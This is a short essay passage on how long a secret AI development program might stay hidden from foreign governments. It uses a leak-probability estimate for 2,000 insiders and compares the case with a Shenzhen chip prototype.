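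The timing of a leak may matter more than whether one happens. Outsiders heard of the Shenzhen prototype within about a year, when it was still far from making chips. An AI program might reach its goal sooner after its first real success, especially if AI systems were doing much of the research. With 2,000 insiders and p = 0.0001, the chance of a leak in the first year is only 18 per cent. Foreign governments might well learn of the program eventually, but only after it had produced the model they feared.
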